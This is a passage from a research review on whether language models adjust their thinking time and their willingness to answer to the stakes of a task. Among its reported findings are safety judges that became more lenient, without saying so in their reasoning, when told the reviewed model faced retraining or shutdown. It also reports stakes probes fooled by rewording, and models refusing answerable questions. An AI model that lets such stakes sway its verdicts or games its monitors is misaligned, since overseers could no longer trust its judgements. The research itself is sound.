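In an exam like this, a model might identify which questions deserve attention and still spend too many tokens on the current one. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested the planning separately. It first had each of 20 models attempt every problem once, and recorded how many tokens the model used and whether its answer was right. Each model then received a set of about 30 problems, with half the tokens it had needed for them, and had to plan which to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to spend on each. *TRIAGE* scored these plans against the recorded results.

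On their scale, 0 is the average result of taking problems in random order and 1 is the best possible plan. The models' plans averaged 0.10 when scored only on the choice and order of problems, and −0.60 when each problem got no more tokens than the plan had assigned to it. The second score is lower partly because the random plans used for comparison had no such limits. But dividing the budget equally among the chosen problems would have closed 57% of the gap between the two scores, so the models' token estimates were worse than an equal split.

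Turning on extended reasoning usually made a model better at solving problems but not consistently better at planning. It did help models plan around questions that had no answer. Ten models left 47% of these out of their plans with extended reasoning, compared with 26% without it.

Every problem in *TRIAGE* was worth one point, so its results measure how well models budget tokens, not whether they think longer when more is at stake. The results are still relevant because a model that correctly judges which tasks are serious could fail at them by giving them too few tokens.

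Training may help with the budgeting. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to predict before each problem whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. The model could also skip the problem immediately.

In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions, each labeled with the number of tokens it had used. They labeled problems the model kept failing as ones to skip. In the second stage, the model worked through sets of three problems, with a total of 1,024 tokens for each set. It earned a reward for a problem only if its answer was correct and its predicted token count matched the number it used.

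The test included sets that began with harder problems, the arrangement that hurt the DeepSeek-V4 models. With 1,024 tokens, the average score on these sets rose from 0.49 to 1.12 out of three. Most of the gain came on the last problem, where success rose from 20% to 61%, while success on the first rose only from 7% to 10%. With 512 tokens, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93, above the 0.49 of the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which had not received this training.

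Much of this improvement came from learning to answer correctly within a tight limit rather than from predicting token use. When Zhao and colleagues trained a version only to answer correctly, it scored slightly higher with 1,024 tokens, at 1.19, but only 0.68 with 512. The predictions therefore seem to help mainly when the token limit is tighter than in training. The main experiments gave one point for every correct answer, so they don't show that a model trained this way would save its tokens for the tasks where failure would do the most harm.

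### Telling the model about the stakes

A developer could also state the stakes in the prompt and hope that the model takes more care. More care should make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the wording may change only how the answer sounds or how readily the model says yes or no.

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, tried a mild version with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. They gave it calculation problems with a prompt that praised either caution or confident, concise answers. The model's hidden reasoning was about 546 characters (roughly 90 words) longer when the prompt praised caution. At medium effort, the model got 15 of 24 answers right under both prompts. At high effort, it got 19 right under the caution prompt and 16 under the confidence prompt.

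Three answers out of 24 could easily be due to chance. The model's tone changed more clearly. It hedged more often when the prompt praised caution, and it made four confident mistakes instead of eight. The experiment had no neutral prompt for comparison, so it can't show whether praise for caution lengthened the reasoning or the request for concise answers shortened it. Neither prompt mentioned the consequences of a mistake.

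Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) did state consequences in *Context Over Content*, a study of models that judge whether other models' responses are safe or unsafe. Three judges assessed the same 1,520 responses under different prompts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The others added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

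The table shows the percentage of responses on one benchmark, HarmBench, that the judges called unsafe. A model instructed to stay within policy wrote the safe responses. The subtly harmful ones presented dangerous information as general knowledge.

| Judge | Responses | No stakes | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Safe | 10.0 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Subtly harmful | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
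| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Safe | 9.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Subtly harmful | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Safe | 14.0 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Subtly harmful | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

These judges usually flagged fewer of both the harmful and the safe responses, and in eight of the nine comparisons the gap between the two groups narrowed. The stakes made them more lenient without making them more accurate, whereas a more careful judge would flag more of the harmful responses and fewer of the safe ones. The release prompt produced the largest drop, 9.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, even though missing a harmful response is a worse mistake than flagging a safe one when millions of people are about to use a model.

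The effect varied by benchmark. On HarmBench, across all four kinds of response in the study, 30 of 36 comparisons moved towards leniency and three towards strictness. On WildGuard, a second safety benchmark, 16 moved towards leniency and 13 towards strictness. DeepSeek-R1-32B ran at a setting that makes its verdicts partly random, so some of its shifts may be noise.

Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning for words about retraining, shutdown, release or consequences in general, and found none. A keyword search can miss paraphrases, but the result suggests that a developer could not rely on the reasoning to find out whether stated stakes had influenced a verdict. The study did not measure whether the judges thought for longer. The stated consequences also fell mainly on the model under review, which gives a judge reason to be sympathetic as well as careful. A warning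 about harm to a patient or a customer might have a different effect.

People do slow down when more is at stake, but that doesn't reliably improve their answers either. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Benjamin Enke and colleagues gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that often mislead people, such as ones where the first intuition is wrong. Some students earned nothing for correct answers, some earned ordinary laboratory pay and some could earn very large sums. Very high pay lengthened response times by about 40% but improved the answers only slightly or not at all. The 40% is a cleaner measure of the response to stakes than o4-mini's 31%, because the students knew how much they could earn and the study compared the same problems at different levels of pay. On problems like these, someone who starts with the wrong approach may just spend longer on it.

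## Whether models answer less readily when errors are penalised more

After thinking, a model has to decide whether its answer is good enough to give, and it should require more confidence when the stakes are higher. Researchers can test this more precisely than they can test thinking time, because a stated penalty for errors implies an exact level of confidence above which the model should answer.

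### The answering threshold

Lei and colleagues give a correct answer a score of +1 and a wrong one a score of −L. A model that refuses a question it had enough information to answer scores −C, because the user then has to look for help elsewhere. If p is the chance that the answer is correct, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is at least as good as refusing when

$$p-(1-p)L \ge -C, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \frac{L-C}{1+L}.$$

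With C = 2, an error penalty of 10 gives a threshold of 8/11, or about 73%, and a penalty of 100 raises it to 98/101, or about 97%. If the penalty for an error is no larger than the penalty for a needless refusal, the threshold is zero or below, and the model should guess no matter how unsure it is.

When refusing carries no penalty, the threshold is L/(1 + L), which is 91% for an error penalty of 10 and 99% for 100. The same rule applied to the migration script. A correct script was worth $100, so a loss of $400 gives L = 4 and a threshold of 80%, equal to the assistant's confidence.

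As with the script, more thinking helps only if it can change the decision. With L = 100 and C = 2, raising p from 80% to 90% doesn't change the decision, but raising it from 90% to 98% makes answering the better choice and improves the expected score from −2 to about −1.

### Telling models the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that they would earn one point for a correct answer, get zero for abstaining, and lose points for a wrong answer. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, so the confidence above which a model should answer ranged from 9% to 99%. The questions covered grade-school arithmetic, graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

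The models rarely abstained, and raising the penalty barely changed how often they did so or how confident they said they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 stated lower confidence with thinking than without it (76% against 85% on average), but its decisions were consistent with that confidence less often (12% of the time against 18%). Instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

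In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) ran a similar test on 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models gave about 70,000 responses to medical exam questions across five penalty conditions and never chose "I don't know", although they were wrong 6% to 36% of the time. The researchers called such models "penalty-blind". At a penalty of 100, even a model that was wrong 6% of the time would average −5 points per question, while one that always chose "I don't know" would score zero.

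Some models mentioned the risk but answered anyway. Given an ambiguous salary problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", but then calculated a figure that was wrong.

Some models did abstain more when the penalty was higher, so "penalty-blind" does not describe them all. On GPQA, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases were still far too small for a rule that requires 99% confidence to answer.

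### A line that matters more than the penalty

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the penalty from that of the wording. The scoring rule gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward t for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the best decision in the same way as raising the error penalty from 1 to 9. In some prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

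The table shows how often 12 versions of small open models abstained, on average, on 500 short factual questions.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The line had a very large effect on behavior, while the threshold had almost none. Abstention was at 93% and had little room to rise, but even in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, the rate rose by at most 3.4 points.

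Without the line, versions of the model OLMo 3 also made inconsistent decisions on about a third to a half of the questions, such as declining a question at one threshold but answering it at a stricter one. A developer who added the line and measured only the abstention rate might conclude that the models had become sensitive to risk, when they were mostly responding to the suggested reply.

Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31, but they still barely adjusted when deciding whether to give their own answers. An inability to compare two numbers therefore doesn't fully explain these two models' behaviour.

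### Why the studies disagree

Moon also cites earlier work in which models did refuse more as penalties rose. Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues found this for frontier models on multiple-choice questions, and Adam Kalai and colleagues found it for four frontier models under the rule that Moon later used. In both studies, the models still didn't refuse often enough in the right cases. The models Kalai and colleagues tested would have scored higher at the two strictest thresholds by refusing every question. Models can also refuse too often. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident.

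Moon's experiment shows directly that the way a prompt offers abstention explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues asked for the model's "best answer" and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule, which may have encouraged models to answer. They also asked for an answer and a confidence level in a single reply. The models Wu tested chose better when they had only the decision to make, or when they worked out the answer, their confidence and the expected score in separate steps.

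How readily a model declines to answer also depends on the questions. Mohamadi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same "I don't know" option on medical and graduate-level science questions, and it used the option only on the science questions. They suggest that models can detect their own uncertainty more easily when questions are harder.

Differences between models explain some of the remaining variation in results. Moon tested four small models on the same benchmark and with the same rule as Kalai's team. None of them abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models that Kalai's team tested did. So some larger models respond to a stated penalty, but no study here found one that responded well enough to rely on.

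### Error costs that nobody states

In most real uses, nobody tells the model how serious a mistake would be. Lei and colleagues' benchmark, UtilityBench, is closer to this situation because the models saw only the questions and a hint to answer if they had enough information and were confident. Half of its 15,000 questions have an answer and half call for a refusal. Each question has its own penalty for errors, which Lei and colleagues estimated from comparisons by seven language models, six of which also took the test. The median penalty is 2, the mean 5.1 and the highest 104.7.

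A correct refusal earns +1 here, so a model also has to consider whether the question has an answer. Let P be the overall chance of giving a correct answer and u the chance that the question has none. For a question with the median cost of 2 and C = 2, answering is worth 3P − 2 and refusing is worth 3u − 2, so the model should answer when P is larger than u.

Lei and colleagues summarize each model's performance in a utility score. They rank the model's replies, placing answers ahead of refusals. Then they replace more and more of the replies with refusals, starting with the lowest-ranked, and average the resulting scores. They rescale this average so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best.

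Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest utility score of 20 models, 0.823, although it answered only 62% of the answerable questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% correctly but scored 0.730, because it refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with Gemini's 92%. When asked for the best treatment for a woman with trembling hands, without being given a diagnosis, Sol recommended a drug, while Gemini declined to answer. But Gemini also refused to say when evidence counts as hearsay, a standard legal definition that Sol gave correctly.

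This ranking depends on C, the penalty for refusing. It stays roughly the same when C is between 0.5 and 4, but at 8 and above it changes considerably in favor of models like Sol that answer more. A developer whose users have no other source of help might therefore prefer Sol.

Neither model seems to have adjusted its caution to the stakes. When Lei and colleagues compared subject areas, the losses from needless refusals did not rise with the average penalty for an error. Gemini's general caution helped it more in areas with higher penalties, while Sol's willingness to answer helped it more in areas with lower ones.

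### Thinking makes models readier to answer

Four models took the test with thinking off and on. The table gives percentages of the answerable questions in the third and fourth columns and of the questions calling for refusal in the fifth. (The wrong-answer rates follow from the published figures.)

| Model | Thinking | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct refusals | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
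| GPT-5.6 Luna | Off | 61% | 27% | 79% | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | High | 77% | 19% | 63% | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Off | 58% | 26% | 86% | 0.727 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 76% | 20% | 68% | 0.729 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Off | 68% | 24% | 85% | 0.768 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | On | 75% | 17% | 76% | 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | Off | 60% | 21% | 82% | 0.748 |
| MiMo V2.5 | On | 74% | 22% | 58% | 0.691 |

On answerable questions, thinking helped every model. Three gave fewer wrong answers, and MiMo gave many more correct answers with about the same number of wrong ones. Thinking did harm on the other half of the benchmark, which contains questions the models should refuse. MiMo answered 18% of these without thinking and 42% with thinking. As a result, thinking raised the utility score slightly for Luna, barely changed it for DeepSeek and Qwen, and lowered it for MiMo.

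A service that receives few unanswerable questions would benefit more from thinking than these scores suggest. For Luna, though, low effort produced the whole gain, with a score of 0.732. Higher effort raised accuracy by about one point but lowered correct refusals by more than three points.

Asking a model to consider the stakes did not reliably help. Lei and colleagues told models to assess the real-world consequences of an error and be more cautious when the consequences were serious. This raised DeepSeek's score from 0.606 with no extra instruction to 0.749, better than the simple hint to refuse when unsure. The simple hint worked better for the other three models, and the instruction about consequences barely changed Qwen3.7 Plus's score, from 0.663 to 0.666.

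### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can have a separate program, rather than the model, decide whether to give an answer. The model produces an answer and a confidence level, and the program withholds the answer if the confidence is below the threshold. A higher penalty then cannot lead to more answers, provided the model's answers and confidence stay the same.

Wang and colleagues applied this rule afterward to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models improved. GPT-5-mini's average score, divided by 1 plus the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But no model reached zero, the score for refusing every question. Inaccurate confidence limits how well the rule can work, and GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, about 84 points above its accuracy.

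Recalibration can correct some of this. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, measured the probability it gave to "yes", and used questions with known answers to convert that probability into a realistic chance of being right. When an external rule applied a threshold to the converted probability, the models answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, they had answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. The external rule scored clearly higher at 0.5, but the two methods scored about the same at 0.75.

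The conversion can fail on unfamiliar material. When Moon calibrated on general trivia and then tested on questions that included many obscure subjects, the external rule let through too many answers at 0.75 and did worse than refusing everything. A company that calibrates on routine customer requests could have the same problem with unusual requests, where mistakes may do the most harm.

### Training with a penalty for errors

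Developers commonly train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward, a guess can never do worse than "I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. (Here λ is the error penalty, not a rate of improvement or a price of compute.)

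They first trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. The copy trained with no penalty got about 15% of answers wrong. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 got fewer than 2% wrong and learned to decline selectively, declining about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. A penalty of 20 was too harsh for the training to work, and the model ended up declining everything. That wasn't the best policy, because the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle even with errors penalised at 20.

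They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. For comparison, they trained another copy to state its confidence accurately and applied the threshold λ/(1 + λ) to the stated confidence outside the model.

| Penalty | Trained for the penalty: correct / wrong / "don't know" | External threshold: correct / wrong / "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% / 11.4% / 0.1% | 88.7% / 11.3% / 0.0% |
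| 1 | 87.6% / 6.3% / 6.1% | 87.3% / 7.4% / 5.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% / 6.1% / 8.2% | 80.9% / 5.8% / 13.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% / 5.2% / 13.0% | 80.9% / 5.8% / 13.3% |
| 10 | 62.9% / 2.8% / 34.4% | 42.7% / 2.6% / 54.7% |

The two methods perform similarly at low penalties. At a penalty of 10, training for the penalty gives about 20 points more correct answers with nearly the same error rate. The external threshold at that penalty is 91%, and the other copy stated a lower confidence than that for many of its correct answers.

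In the last two rows, too, caution reduces correct answers as well as errors. Raising the training penalty from 5 to 10 removes 2.5 points of errors and 19 points of correct answers. That improves the overall score if each error is penalised by 10, since it avoids about 25 points of penalties, but lowers it if each error is penalised by 5.

Keeping a separate model for every level of risk is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with a penalty that varied by problem and was stated in the prompt. This model answered "I don't know" more often when the stated penalty was higher, but the rate rose by only 8 points over the full range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

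This is probably because a model can do fairly well in such training without using the stated penalty. If its answers don't depend on that number, its expected reward is the share of correct answers minus the average penalty times the share of errors. The penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 average 3.6, and a model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the adjustable one.

A system can also use "I don't know" answers to decide which problems get more computation. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to a less cautious one after every refusal. This method answered 90.0% of problems correctly with an average of 1.58 attempts. That is close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 attempts by the model trained without a penalty. But the sequence ended with that same model, which brought the error rate back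 up to 10.0%. At a penalty of 10, the sequence would average about −0.10 points per problem, compared with +0.35 for the most cautious model alone. When errors are heavily penalised, a system that retries after a refusal should still be able to give a refusal as its final answer.

Trained caution can also be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow two stated thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, the trained model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered at least 93% when also asked to keep its reply to a few words. Training on four thresholds made it follow them more consistently, but the same request still overrode its caution.

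### Training models to apply stated costs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, had more success with a single model that responds to the penalties in its prompt. They gave small models a description of a case and a choice between acting and holding back. If the penalty is A for acting needlessly and B for failing to act when necessary, the model should act when the probability that action is necessary is at least A/(A + B).

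In one case, a university has to decide whether to give a student extra support. The penalty is 100 for unneeded support and 1,000 for an avoidable dropout, so it should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 9%. The high penalty for an avoidable dropout is a reason to act on weak evidence, whereas in the earlier tests a high penalty was a reason to hold back.

Yamin and colleagues first asked each model for the probability of the event without mentioning costs. They then gave the same evidence with different costs, and asked again for the probability and also for a decision. When the six models answered directly, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The probabilities also shifted by roughly 16 to 24 points beyond random variation.

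Written reasoning helped the more capable models apply the penalties. For three of the six models, it reduced contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8%. UtilityBench may have shown less benefit from thinking because its models had to work out how serious an error would be and whether the question had an answer.

Fine-tuning reduced the errors further. The training examples paired the model's original probability with the action that followed from it, and some included the calculation. When the examples included the calculation, the same three models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions where the costs appeared in a familiar form, such as an insurance premium or a bet. The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of presenting costs. On those, two of the three models did worse than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason.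 The tests measure whether a decision fits the model's own probability estimate, so a model can pass them even if that estimate is badly wrong.

Two differences may explain why one model learned to adjust here when Mohamadi's adjustable model barely did. The model here was trained on examples that gave the correct action for each set of costs, while Mohamadi's model had to learn the policy from rewards. The model here also judged events from evidence in the prompt instead of judging its own ability to solve a problem, which may be easier to learn.

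Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details in some cases. The right response was to name what was missing and make no decision. Before training, models answering directly recognized which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, they did so in 85% to 99.7%. For five of the six base models, the most accurate system used two trained models, one to check whether both costs were given and one to make the decision if they were. These pairs handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly from start to finish.

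## Estimating the stakes before the model acts

When the prompt stated how bad an error would be, Yamin and colleagues' models could take that into account. Most requests don't state this, so a system that matches thinking time to the stakes has to estimate them, usually before the model attempts the task.

A rough estimate of the stakes may be enough to decide how long to think. On the exponential curve with λ = 0.5, a system that mistakes a $1,000 error for a $100 one thinks for 15,200 tokens instead of 19,800, and its expected total cost rises from 22 cents to 35. Mistaking a $100 error for a $1,000 one adds only 3 cents. The estimate's accuracy matters more when the error rate falls slowly with more thinking. On the power curve with α = 1, a tenfold mistake in either direction raises the total cost by 74%. The system also has to rank tasks correctly if the budget covers extra compute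 for only some of them.

### Estimates from a bug report

He and colleagues used three classes of seriousness, ranging from cosmetic faults to silent data corruption. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assigned the reference labels after reading each of the 300 software issues together with its correct fix. A working system wouldn't have the fix until it had solved the issue, so He and colleagues had the same model rate each issue again from the bug report alone, including any file names the report mentioned.

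| Reference label | Predicted low | Predicted middle | Predicted high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 13 | 0 | 60 |
| Middle | 11 | 140 | 45 | 196 |
| High | 0 | 5 | 39 | 44 |

The two ratings matched on 226 issues, or 75%. They would match on 42% even if they were unrelated, because both put most issues in the middle class. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than chance, and 1 when they always agree. Here κ is (75 − 42)/(100 − 42), or 0.57, which statisticians usually call moderate.

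The predictor rated 39 of the 44 most serious issues as high and the other five as middle. Across six collections of tasks, covering software, database queries, finance and mathematics, it gave none of 110 serious tasks a low rating. But 45 of the 84 issues it rated high belonged in the middle class. These false alarms waste a little money if a high rating only adds some thinking, but they more than double an engineer's work if it sends the task to the engineer for approval.

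Some of the agreement may exist only because the same model produced both ratings. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the predictions instead, κ fell to 0.38. Sonnet identified only 23 of the 44 serious issues, although it too rated none of the 44 as low.

### Checks against people and other models

A model can agree with its own labels even if they have little to do with real harm, so He and colleagues also compared the labels with human judgement. Three people rated 75 of the issues without seeing the fixes. Their majority rating agreed with the predictor at κ = 0.52 and with the reference labels at 0.50, while a simple keyword rule reached only 0.22. One rater was an author, and all three first practised on nine tasks with reference labels, which may have raised the agreement.

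Another check used decisions that software maintainers had made for their own reasons. After fixing a bug in the newest version of a program, maintainers sometimes backport the fix, which means adding it to older versions that people still use. They have more reason to do this when the bug is serious. They backported 8% of the fixes in the lowest class, 21% in the middle class and 42% in the highest.

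Part of that rise comes from differences between projects, some of which rarely backport anything. In the pooled data, the odds of a backport were 3.34 times as high for the most serious class as for the others. When He and colleagues compared issues within the same project, the odds ratio fell to 1.76, which could be due to chance. Other signs of maintainers' concern, such as the number of comments and the time to accept a fix, did not differ between the classes.

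The labels depend heavily on the choice of model. Given the same definitions and fixes, DeepSeek's chat model put 55% of the issues in the highest class, compared with 15% for Qwen. The two models agreed on 48% of issues, and κ was only 0.18. A developer who can give extra compute to only a quarter of tasks learns little from a label that covers more than half of them. Finer scores help somewhat. When DeepSeek and GPT-4o scored the issues from 0 to 100, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.50.

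Models seem to judge severity more consistently when they don't have to work out the consequences themselves. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a model compared pairs of stated harms, from short delays to 100 deaths. A single severity scale matched 98% of its choices, and the order broadly followed the intended stakes. Lei and colleagues also used comparisons to set the error costs in UtilityBench, because judgements of consequences depend on shared reference points. Costs set this way are relative to the other items compared, so they don't give a developer a dollar figure.

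Concrete definitions may help too. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agents' actions on seven levels, according to whether an action is reversible, affects other people or gives anyone new access. Three models from different companies applied this scale to 188 records of agents' actions. Their agreement was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to κ but accounts for the order of the levels.

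That was easier than predicting the effect of a bug, because the actions had already happened and half of the records showed no harmful effect. All three models also failed to recognize chains of escalating actions. For example, they graded sending a file to an outsider and then deleting it no higher than only sending it. Still, a developer could ask the same three questions about a tool call before it runs.

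### The same bug in different settings

Some disagreements about how serious a bug is can't be settled until someone specifies where the software will run. He et al. had DeepSeek and GPT-4o rate the same 100 issues from 0 to 100 for each of four settings. The table shows the average ratings when the models could see the fixes.

| Setting | DeepSeek | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Personal hobby project | 22.9 | 27.4 |
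| Internal business tool with human review | 26.2 | 28.4 |
| Payment service | 50.6 | 34.2 |
| Safety-critical industrial control system | 64.7 | 42.5 |

The order of the ratings also changed, so a system with a fixed budget would choose some different issues for extra compute. He and colleagues took the 25 issues that each model rated most serious for the hobby project from the bug reports alone, and compared them with its top 25 for the industrial system. The two lists shared only nine issues for DeepSeek (36%) and 13 for GPT-4o (52%). Two random lists would share about six. Some of the difference is probably noise, since a model might not choose the same 25 twice even for one setting.

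Stakes depend on the deployment as well as the task. The same bug report about a rounding error could describe a program that splits restaurant bills or one that calculates insulin doses. No predictor can reliably tell which from the report alone if the text doesn't indicate it, so someone who knows how the software is used has to specify the stakes.

The developer can describe the setting in the prompt, as He and colleagues did, or assign stakes to the tools an agent may use. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives tools that read internal data a weight of 0.5, tools that read outside data 1.0, reversible changes 2.5 and irreversible ones, such as wire transfers, 5.0. The framework limits how much the number of tools can add to the total, because if the weights were simply summed, an agent with 20 harmless lookup tools would score 10, twice as much as an agent that can only send money.

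Fixed weights are easy to apply, and a user can't change them by rewording a request. But they are crude, because a wire transfer has a weight of 5.0 whether it moves $5 or $10,000. When a tool call includes an amount of money, a system can estimate the stakes directly from that amount.

### Reading stakes from a model's activations

Having a second model rate every request takes time and money. A cheaper option is to use calculations the main model already performs. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to detect a property of the text from them. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to study what information activations contain, and more recently adapted them to monitor models for safety.

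In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish high-stakes from low-stakes conversations, using about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, social media posts and conversations with tool use. Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes conversation, a probe scored the high-stakes one higher about 92% of the time. Medium-sized language models did about as well but needed roughly a million times as much computation.

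The probes would do less well in ordinary use, because McKenzie and colleagues had removed conversations with ambiguous stakes and half of the remaining test conversations were high-stakes. With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. If one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, that probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones in 10,000 conversations. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, followed by a check that uses more compute.

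More artificial training examples would probably add little. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that high-stakes probes on Gemma-3-27B largely stopped improving after 110 to 170 of them. Probes trained on conversations from the test collections ranked pairs correctly 98% of the time, so the activations contain almost everything needed to reproduce the labels.

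However, GPT-4o assigned those labels in both studies. When McKenzie and colleagues rated a sample by hand, two people agreed 78% of the time on whether a conversation was high-stakes, and a person agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. The label also covers more than the harm a mistake could cause. It includes requests for help harassing people, where a competent answer does the harm and thinking longer about how to help would be the wrong response.

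Context is a problem for probes too. They missed many high-stakes cases of tool use where the stakes depended on the deployment, such as a routine request for a stock price from an agent that serves a financial company. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probes, so developers can specify stakes by labelling examples.

For agents, a more useful probe would estimate the risk of the next action. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk, using activations from just before the agent wrote the call. Another program first extracted features from the activations, and the probes used these features because they are easier for people to inspect than the activations themselves.

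| Result | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probe | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Medium-risk calls rated correctly | 57% | 47% |
| High-risk calls rated correctly | 71% | 69% |
| High-risk calls rated low | 25% | 24% |

The accuracy is high mostly because low-risk calls are common. The probes rated about a quarter of high-risk calls as low risk, which He and colleagues' predictor never did. Probes that read the activations directly were more accurate, at 94.0% and 96.3%. But on a different benchmark, both kinds of probe matched the risk labels only 44% to 53% of the time. In one trading task there, a probe rated all five steps as high risk, including looking up account information.

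Tatsat and Shater assigned the training labels by looking for keywords in tool names. For example, sending an email counted as high risk regardless of who received it. A developer could look up the same label in a table as soon as the agent names the tool. The probe gives its estimate slightly earlier, but a system using the table could still pause the call and have the agent think again before running it.

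In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) changed the model's activations instead of reading them. They averaged the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over 50 high-stakes prompts and over 50 low-stakes ones, and called the difference between the averages a "high-stakes direction". Adding this direction to the activations while the model answered a low-stakes question made the answer more cautious, and subtracting it during a high-stakes question made the answer more confident.

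They did not test whether the direction could identify high-stakes requests. Adding the direction may also have disrupted the model in other ways. With it added, the model answered a question about whether to take a walk or stretch with advice about buying a laptop. The experiment suggests that developers can make a model sound more careful, but it does not show that the model has judged the stakes correctly.

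### Wording and manipulation

An estimate that relies on wording can change even when the stakes don't. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request, and so did hiding the request in a question about holiday plans.

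Wording can also affect whether an agent acts. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) gave agents documents under a legal hold, which in the test meant they should stop. One version used emphatic warnings, and the other stated the facts, including that the document was an exhibit in an active lawsuit and that its record showed a litigation hold. The table shows how often each agent stopped.

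| Model | Emphatic warning | Facts only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 100% | 0% |
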